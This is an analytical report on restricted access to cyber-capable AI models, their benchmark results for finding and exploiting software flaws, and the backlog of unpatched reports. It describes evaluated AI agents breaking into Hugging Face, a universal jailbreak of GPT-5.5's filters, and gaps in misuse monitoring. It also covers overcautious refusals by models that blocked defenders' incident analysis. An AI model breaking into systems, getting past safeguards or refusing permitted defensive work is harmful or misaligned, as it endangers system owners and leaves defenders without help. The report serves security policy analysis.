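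But the reported access came through a contractor for Anthropic, not a partner, so a programme with five members would have had the same weakness. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but nobody has produced evidence for this.

The case does count against the argument that a small group is easy to watch. If Bloomberg's source was right, outsiders used Anthropic's most closely guarded model for two weeks. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed before reporters asked.

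As far as anyone has reported, the group used Mythos but did not copy it. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says that the users "leaked" the model, which could suggest that it was circulating freely. A stolen copy could have done much more harm, because a company cannot take it back the way it can shut off an account that the wrong people are using.

### What an identity check shows

OpenAI's verification had a different weakness. A photo of a passport shows who an applicant is, and a background check may show where they work, but neither shows what they plan to do. An identity check still deters some people, because they know the company could trace an attack back to them, and it lets OpenAI ban a person instead of just an email address. But it does little to stop a qualified security tester who decides to break into a system without permission.

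In OpenAI's example from May, GPT-5.5-Cyber built an attack on a live website from a prompt that supplied only the address, with no proof that the user owned the site or had the owner's consent. OpenAI instead relies on vetting the user beforehand, agreeing on approved uses, and monitoring afterwards.

The monitoring has gaps, as OpenAI admitted when it warned of limits on customers whose prompts it doesn't store. Those customers may have good reasons for wanting no record, because a company that asks a model to search its own product for flaws is sending OpenAI a list of ways to attack the people who use that product. The best-run security teams may be the least willing to leave that list on another company's servers.

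Use through other companies' platforms is even harder to check. Suppose a consultancy builds a scanning tool on a cloud company's version of the model and offers it to forty clients. The clients write the prompts, but OpenAI has verified only the customer it knows about. It may see only requests from the cloud company and be unable to tell which client sent each one, or whether that client owns the system it is asking about.

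Privacy and oversight may conflict less than OpenAI's warning implied. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. An automated monitor still has to distinguish attackers from defenders largely by what they type, and one company had already experienced the effects of safeguards getting this wrong that summer.

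### When safeguards turn away the victim

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July it discovered that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it was evaluating when the break-in happened.

The intruders left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to read it, work out the order of events and list the passwords and keys that the agents had touched. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

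Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen credentials left its systems. According to Fortune (2026), a later Hugging Face report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had "refused a large part of that work".

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made the case central to his September keynote at the company's conference. "They turned to AI for the forensics, and the model refused," he said, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). He complained that the best AI in the world had been built for "everyone but the defenders", and concluded that the attackers had frontier AI and the victims did not.

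Kurtz knew the case well because CrowdStrike was among the outside advisers OpenAI had brought in. He was also launching a rival product that day, SafeMind, which CrowdStrike developed with Nvidia. It includes models that CrowdStrike says it built specifically for defenders.

His account of the refusal matches Hugging Face's, but his conclusion is too broad. Hugging Face had access to a capable model, and it did not report that the refusals had let the intruders do more damage. The attackers were models under test at OpenAI, including one not yet available to the public, so the case does not show that criminals have better AI than their victims.

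The refusals still did harm. Hugging Face has the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, but a company without them might have had to read the log by hand while the intruder was still inside its systems. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and vet a model they can run on their own machines before they need one. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

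The case does support giving more defenders verified access in advance. OpenAI says TAC members meet fewer refusals on tasks including malware analysis, which is closely related to reading an intruder's log. But defenders need approval before an attack, because a company that has just discovered a break-in cannot wait for someone to review its application. A programme limited to fifty or even two hundred organisations will leave out most future victims. When commercial models refuse their requests, these victims can use an open-weight model with no access restrictions, as Hugging Face did. The refusal then delays the defender and gives the provider no control over what happens next.

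### How the two programmes drew closer in June

On June 2 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing once they had met its security requirements. The new members filled many of the gaps in the first group, including power, water and healthcare, and many supplied code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic was still choosing partners whose security would help protect everyone downstream. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

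But Anthropic also accepted much of OpenAI's case. It wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Anthropic's 200 or so partners were one in a thousand of them. To reach more, it planned to scale up its Cyber Verification Program, which was very similar in outline to OpenAI's TAC and would give approved organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks.

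For everyone else, Anthropic offered Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches. Trusted security teams could also request the tools Anthropic had built to help partners search for flaws. The company still would not make a Mythos-class model generally available, because it thought no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop misuse.

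OpenAI moved in the other direction with its June 1 requirement for phishing-resistant logins, which tightened the rules for people it had already let in. A passkey, for example, works only on the genuine website, so a criminal with a fake login page gets nothing usable. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems offered this protection, and OpenAI would take their word for it.

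The new rule addresses stolen accounts, one of the more likely ways for access to leak from a programme with thousands of members, but it does not stop members from misusing their own accounts.

OpenAI had also become more selective with its most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it opened to "a smaller set of partners". It said it was working with security vendors because they "sit where model capability can become customer protection". Anthropic had made essentially the same argument for Glasswing a month earlier. OpenAI expected to widen access as its verification and monitoring improved, and Anthropic was promising roughly the same.

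By early June, each company had limited its most sensitive model to a small group and planned to verify many more people. They still disagreed on whether safeguards were good enough to release such a capable model to the general public.

### Whether the companies should decide at all

Some people who agreed with Anthropic's decision disliked that Anthropic was the one making it. The futurist Sinéad Bovell thought the company was right to withhold Mythos if its claims were even roughly correct. But in *Everything Runs on Software. None of It Is Secure* (Bovell), she objected that a San Francisco start-up was making decisions about society's exposure to cyber risk that governments were not yet equipped to make. She pointed out that cars have to pass crash tests and drugs have to pass trials before they are sold, while the safety of software still depends largely on good intentions. She wrote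 that Anthropic had "made the right call" but that not every company would.

Her objection applies equally to OpenAI. Objective criteria make a company's choices more predictable, but the company can change the criteria at any time, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in them.

In practice the US government was already involved. Around the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about how to bring more parties in, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*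 (2026). On June 2, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed, and said it followed weeks of close work with the government and others.

Less than two weeks later, the government intervened much more forcefully, imposing export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, and the related Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

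A rule based on nationality selects users very differently from either company's programme. It would exclude a German engineer who maintains software that American hospitals use, but admit an American criminal. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that House members from both parties asked the administration why it had acted and whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same treatment. They called the move "a significant new application of export control authorities".

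Bovell's own opening example is a reason for caution about handing the decision to governments. The US National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years in order to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool. Within weeks, North Korea had built the tool into WannaCry, ransomware that forced British hospitals to cancel operations and turn ambulances away. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The agency had far more experience of keeping secrets than Anthropic or OpenAI, but it too lost control of a dangerous tool.

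A public body could still set the rules for access without holding the models, as a drug regulator decides what companies may sell without making drugs. That would address Bovell's complaint about private power, but only for companies the regulator has authority over. She acknowledged that open models, whose release no single actor controls, might make the question irrelevant.

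## How far did the new models exceed what anyone could already use?

Anthropic's case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview depended on the model doing things that public models could not. When Anthropic announced it on April 7, outsiders could already use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which could both find serious flaws. Tests from the next two months suggest that Mythos Preview was somewhat better than these models at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. OpenAI closed part of the gap when it released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

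Getting from a large body of code to a successful attack takes several kinds of work:

- choosing which code to read, since an operating system has far more of it than anyone can check closely;
- spotting a flaw in that code;
- rejecting false alarms, meaning reports of flaws that are not real;
- building an exploit;
- carrying out a whole attack, which usually means moving from machine to machine until the attacker reaches something valuable.

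Most of the tests covered only one or two of these stages, but people often quoted them as if they covered all five.

### AISLE's test with a single function

AISLE, a start-up of a few dozen people in Prague, runs an AI system that finds flaws in open-source software and proposes fixes. Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, reported an experiment with eight inexpensive models. Fort gave each model the FreeBSD function in which Mythos Preview had found its 17-year-old flaw, and told it that the function handles login details arriving over the network and that the length of those details comes from the incoming message. Each model answered once and could not run the code.

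All eight models detected the overflow, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model that cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview.

Fort then asked seven of the models whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. All of them sketched an attack, but he had told them in the question that two of the usual protections did not apply. One of these was a check value, which Anthropic's researchers had noticed was missing only while building their exploit. When Fort added that the attack code was too long for the available space, none of the models proposed spreading it over several messages, as Mythos Preview had done. Some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test.

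The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Finding it requires recognizing that very large numbers can wrap around and make the program's comparisons give the wrong answer. Fort's prompt included a hint to consider wraparound. Only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the full reasoning, and it proposed essentially the same repair OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, recovered most of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

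Fort concluded that ability in security work is "jagged", so a model's success on one task is a poor predictor of how it will do on the next. He called his results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said they did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw by themselves. People who cited the article as proof that small models could match Mythos Preview went well beyond what he had claimed.

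### Why false alarms matter

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and on April 9 added results for six models, each tested three times on the flawed and the repaired code.

Every model found the flaw in the old code every time. On the repaired code, 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs and Qwen3 32B in two, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. The usual error was a claim that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

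This makes the original score of eight out of eight much less impressive, because a model that reports a flaw in both versions may not have understood what was wrong with the first.

False alarms become expensive when a model reads a whole program. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and that a model finds all ten. An engineer needs half an hour to check each report. The workload then depends almost entirely on how often the model raises a false alarm about one of the 9,990 sound functions:

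| False-alarm rate | False reports | Share of all reports that are real | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 999 | 1% | 505 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | 55 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 10 hours |

At the 10% rate, the engineer would need about three months of full-time work to find ten flaws. The rate in Fort's test was two in three, but it would presumably be lower for ordinary functions, because repaired code looks a lot like flawed code. Fort also thought his prompt had pushed the models towards finding something.

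Running the same model again is a poor way to filter out false alarms, because half of the models Fort tested made the same mistake three times in a row. No model was reliable in both of his false-alarm tests. One used repaired FreeBSD code, and the other used a short program that seems to pass a user's text into a database command but discards it. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that was always right about the FreeBSD code, was wrong about the short program.

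Fort took the false alarms as support for his main argument that the system around the model matters more than the model. A harness can run the program and check whether the suspected flaw makes it crash, which a model reading an isolated function cannot do. Anthropic's harness did this too. A model that can build exploits has an even better check, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real.

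### The same flaws in whole files

Vidoc Security, which sells an AI tool for finding flaws, ran a more realistic test on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two leading public models of early April. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how it gave the models the files that contained five of Anthropic's published cases. The model first planned how to divide the file into pieces, and a separate agent then examined each piece and could consult other files. Vidoc ran each model three times on each case. Botan and wolfSSL, which appear in the results below, are cryptography libraries.

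| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL | Partial | Partial |

The title is too strong, because at least one of the models fully reproduced three of the five cases, and neither reproduced the other two. A "partial" result can also be less useful than it sounds. In the closest attempt at the wolfSSL flaw, the model found the right code and reported a missing check, but it named the wrong check and was wrong about what an attacker could do. A maintainer who relied on that report might have fixed the wrong thing.

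Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD exploit or say how many false alarms its agents raised. One of its published prompts covers piece 30 of 42 in the FreeBSD file, so the agents must have read a lot of sound code for each flaw they found. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning a thousand could cost up to $30,000.

Semgrep, the software security firm whose founder had thought the reaction to Mythos was excessive, got a very different result. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five public models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability in it. Each model had eight attempts, and none found the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. They mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the right function.

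Vidoc and Semgrep used two of the same models on the same two flaws, so the difference in their results probably came from the harness. This supports Fort's view that a good system can get much more out of an ordinary model. It also means someone who simply asked a public model to check a file in April could easily have missed what Vidoc found. Semgrep's result does not show how Mythos Preview would have done in only eight attempts, because Anthropic had run many copies of it in parallel.

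### Searching a whole codebase

Even Vidoc's models had help, because Vidoc knew which files contained the flaws. Mythos Preview had to find those files among thousands of others, which critics of AISLE's test called the hard part.

Attacks on websites provide some evidence for this. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated networks, most agents did much better once the researchers told them which web addresses were vulnerable. The paper names exploring a system and planning a multi-step attack as the main remaining obstacles.

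AISLE responded with a deliberately simple scanner. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a single-file program that runs a cheap model on each part of a codebase in turn. Fort tried it on the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels (the core of each operating system), and it detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing it to the right function. He did not claim that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the independent researcher clearbluejar, says that AISLE had done this for under $100 with GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. clearbluejar repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, and clearbluejar had to run the test again to understand why. The approach works but does not yet look dependable.

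Fort also cited the record of his company, AISLE. In June, his *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* compared the flaws that software projects had publicly credited AISLE and Anthropic with finding. Each had three in FreeBSD, though AISLE found its three after the developers had fixed Anthropic's best-known one. In the April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, AISLE received credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had also reported, 63 days earlier.

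AISLE found these flaws in whole codebases and the maintainers confirmed them, which counters the complaint that it only succeeded with selected snippets. The findings are less useful for comparing the models, because the number of flaws a company finds depends on how long it looks and how much it spends, and AISLE had been searching such projects since mid-2025. As of April, Anthropic had also disclosed less than 1% of what Mythos Preview had found. Fort acknowledged that both companies might have unpublished findings.

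Not everyone could already use a system like AISLE's, either. It relies on widely available models, but security experts spent a long time building the software around them. A skilled company could match some of Mythos Preview's discoveries in April, but most programmers with a subscription to Opus 4.6 probably could not. If Mythos Preview needed simpler software around it, it would have been a real advance for those programmers and for inexperienced attackers.

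Other results also suggest that Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was modest:

- Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from a Mythos scan. His team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms. Other AI tools had already scanned curl and presumably found the easier flaws, so this was a hard test.
- In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 setups in the share of known flaws it found. The test covered only one type of website flaw, however, and Semgrep ran Mythos through a product designed to look for many types at once. It also graded Mythos by a different method from the others.
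- Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a later OpenAI model found new zero-days in widely used software. GPT-5.5 had been able to find the most severe ones too. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies, concluded that this ability was not new.

XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, was more impressed, calling Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But XBOW thought it was weaker at confirming whether an exploit worked, and said the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. The companies Axios spoke to generally got the best results when experienced researchers guided the model and checked its work.

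### Building exploits

Mythos Preview's lead is much clearer in exploits. It had already outdone every other model on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws from Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) compares more models on a larger set of 898 flaws. The first column of figures below shows how many flaws each model exploited within two hours with the usual defences off. The researchers then turned the defences on and retried the successful cases.

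| Model | Defences off | Defences on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 was the best model available to the public when Anthropic made its announcement. Mythos Preview exploited about three times as many flaws as GPT-5.4 with the defences off, and 15 times as many with them on. The second comparison is closer to real attacks because most computers have such defences. The defences still stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits.

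GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos Preview and beat it in one area, the Linux kernel, where it exploited 22 flaws compared with 12 for Mythos Preview. With the defences on, it exploited eight compared with three. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially important sign of advanced ability.

When the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding with new flaws near the end. The two-hour results therefore understate what a patient attacker could do with Mythos Preview.

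The comparison favoured Mythos Preview somewhat, because Anthropic ran the trials of its own model and gave it a file of instructions that the others did not have. But the file is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Mythos Preview's 157 successes and Opus 4.6's 15. Mythos Preview had a similar lead on ExploitBench, where every model used the same harness.

The scores also measure what the models could do without their safeguards, not what the public could get them to do. Wang and colleagues had special access through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security researchers. When they switched GPT-5.5's ordinary filters back on and used their standard prompt, the filters blocked every attempt, usually before the model had done anything.

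But in six hours, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting GPT-5.5 that got past those filters on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. A skilled attacker may therefore have been able to use much of GPT-5.5's ability, while an unskilled one who just asked for an exploit would have been refused.

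### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested whether the models could go beyond individual exploits, starting with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

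AISI later tested GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error and smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's score between the two reports.

A real attack requires many such steps in the right order. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move between machines until it reaches a protected database.

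Mythos Preview took over this network in three of its ten attempts in April. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later took over the network in two of ten attempts.

AISI's May update to these results, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but earlier models had got stuck on its office computers before reaching the industrial part.

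Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally good models succeeded nine times in total across 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that Mythos Preview was really ahead, but it does not show by how much.

AISI's two simulated networks lacked active defenders and many common security tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. This matters a lot in a long attack. If each of 32 steps had an independent 2% chance of alerting a security team, an intruder would go unnoticed about half the time, and at 5% per step, about one time in five. Nobody knows the real figures for these models, which had no reason to avoid detection in AISI's tests.

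AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Many organisations have weak defences, so even this limited conclusion was a good reason for concern.

### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

In June, the research group Epoch AI tried to combine all the public results. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, on a single scale and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

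Epoch AI also explains why many people thought the two models were equal. AISI and some other testers had first used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version on April 7, so the test results the British government published in mid-April understated the capabilities of the model those partners had.

Many of the older tests had also become too easy to separate the best models. In AISI's set of shorter tasks, for example, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Harder tests such as ExploitBench showed the difference.

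The seven-month estimate is rough. Epoch AI's 90% range is three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five for GPT-5.5, so the ranges overlap. Epoch also concluded that Mythos Preview was "much better" than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. The results on ExploitBench, where the gap was very large, support this better than those on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 had about three-quarters as many successes. A lead of a few months also would not last long, since AISI later found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed ones by only four to seven months.

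Epoch AI was less sure how far ahead the new models were at finding flaws, because no public test of this skill was still hard enough to be useful. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

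Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. The evidence came mainly from users. Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl both said the model raised few false alarms, although three of the five reports on curl were wrong. Three bad reports take little time to reject, but a weaker model might have produced hundreds.

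Anthropic's claim of a leap in building exploits has much better support than its claim of a leap in finding flaws. A fair test of the second claim would give Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same large codebase, harness and budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms from each. Nobody seems to have published such a test in spring 2026.

AISLE and Vidoc were right that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to start finding flaws, but neither tested the ability that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic restricted a model whose clearest advantage was in attack, yet mostly wanted its partners to find and fix flaws. Exploits do help defenders decide what to fix first, however. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview to work out which minor flaws an attacker could combine into a serious attack.

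### The missing scores for GPT-5.4-Cyber

Almost none of these results are about GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI gave no scores for it on April 14. AISI and its US counterpart had the model for evaluation by April 16, according to OpenAI, but neither appears to have published results.

The best substitute is evidence about GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI adapted to make GPT-5.4-Cyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it strong on individual tasks but weaker in long attacks that required keeping track of many steps. AISI's results fit this description. GPT-5.4 completed about half the expert tasks, and in The Last Ones it did no better than Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps.

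ExploitGym gives a rough idea of how much GPT-5.4-Cyber could have gained just by refusing less. Wang and colleagues had switched off the external filters for GPT-5.4, but the model still refused 36 of the 898 tasks. If it had attempted those and succeeded as often as it did on the rest, it would have added about two successes to its 54. Even if it had succeeded at all 36, it would have had 90, well below Mythos Preview's 157.

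This estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.4-Cyber learned from its extra training, such as how to analyse compiled programs. No public test measures how much that training helped.

GPT-5.4-Cyber's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, does have a published score on the CyberGym test. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper about training models for security work, lists it at 85.6%, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview's 83.1%. The test requires triggering a known flaw from a description, which is much easier than building an exploit. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, meaning the best models are already close to the highest achievable score. The result is therefore little help in judging which model is more dangerous, and even less help in judging GPT-5.4-Cyber.

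No published test supported the idea that OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview on April 14. AISI's finding that the two companies' models were similar applies to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month. A company with only GPT-5.4-Cyber in mid-April could probably find many of the same flaws as a Glasswing partner, but it was probably worse at telling which ones an attacker could exploit.

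## Could defenders fix flaws before attackers had the same tools?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. But finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to check that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software and write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Restricted access protects users from a particular flaw only if:

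head start > time to find + time to check + time to report + time to patch + time to install

All times are measured from the day defenders first use the model, and the head start ends when attackers have an equally good model. If the delays add up to 150 days and the head start is 120 days, attackers have 30 days to find and use a flaw that defenders already know about.

The inequality is a simplification. Attackers with a new model still need time to search, which gives defenders a little longer. But defenders had no head start on flaws that any public model could find in April.

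### Thousands of findings, hundreds of patches

On May 22, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It said that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, disclose and patch them. The update gives no total for the partners' repairs, but it does give figures for the open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned itself:

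| High or critical flaws in open-source software | Number by May 22 |
| --- | --- |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of the reports were recent. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

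The 90-day convention could reasonably explain the small number of patches in May, but it explains much less by autumn. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws of every severity that its models have found in open-source software. On May 22 it showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a patch had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

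Maintainers had therefore been patching about three of these flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more. The situation is probably better than that, because the count misses some patches and many of the reported flaws are minor or may not be real.

There was also a backlog of reports that had not reached the maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009, but just 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports directly, without an independent check.

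VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, 15 more than in September. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, called the result "a staggering failure". Even by the dashboard's higher count of 629, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch.

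VulnCheck also found that the number of entries marked as duplicates had risen from two to 1,670 in the same two months. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. Any others are flaws that someone else also found, which is good for users but weakens the idea that defenders had a head start, since attackers could have found them too.

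Anthropic's partners were presumably doing better, because most were fixing their own products. Palo Alto Networks' latest release in May had more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic said that companies using Claude Security, its scanning product, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model. It attributed this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of having to go through volunteers.

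The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that by October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July. Anthropic had rated more than 33,000 of its verified flaws high or critical, and thought the true total was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. These counts cover only the first two delays in the inequality, finding and checking.

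David Lindner of Contrast Security had expected from the start that repair would be the problem. Speaking about known vulnerabilities, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." In April he pointed out that more than 99% of Mythos Preview's discoveries had no patch, but this was weak evidence because Anthropic had announced them only six days earlier. The November figures support his view much better.

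Lindner also concluded that the new model did not "really" change anything, which goes too far. A company can tolerate many unfixed flaws while few people know how to exploit them, but less easily once a model can write the exploits. How soon attackers get such a model matters more when companies are slow to fix flaws.

### Good reports, and too many of them

Firefox was the best case for giving defenders a head start. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla has paid staff, controls its own code and can send fixes directly to users.

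The file-transfer tool curl has about thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Stenberg, closed the project's paid bug-reporting scheme on February 1 because people were flooding it with worthless AI-written reports. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the reports improved in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

By late May curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described this as "a tsunami coming over us." For each report, the team has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an explanation. Stenberg was doing little else, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

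Mythos Preview contributed very little to the fixes in curl. After its scan on May 6 found only one minor flaw, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. The next release, in late June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). AISLE found six of the 18.

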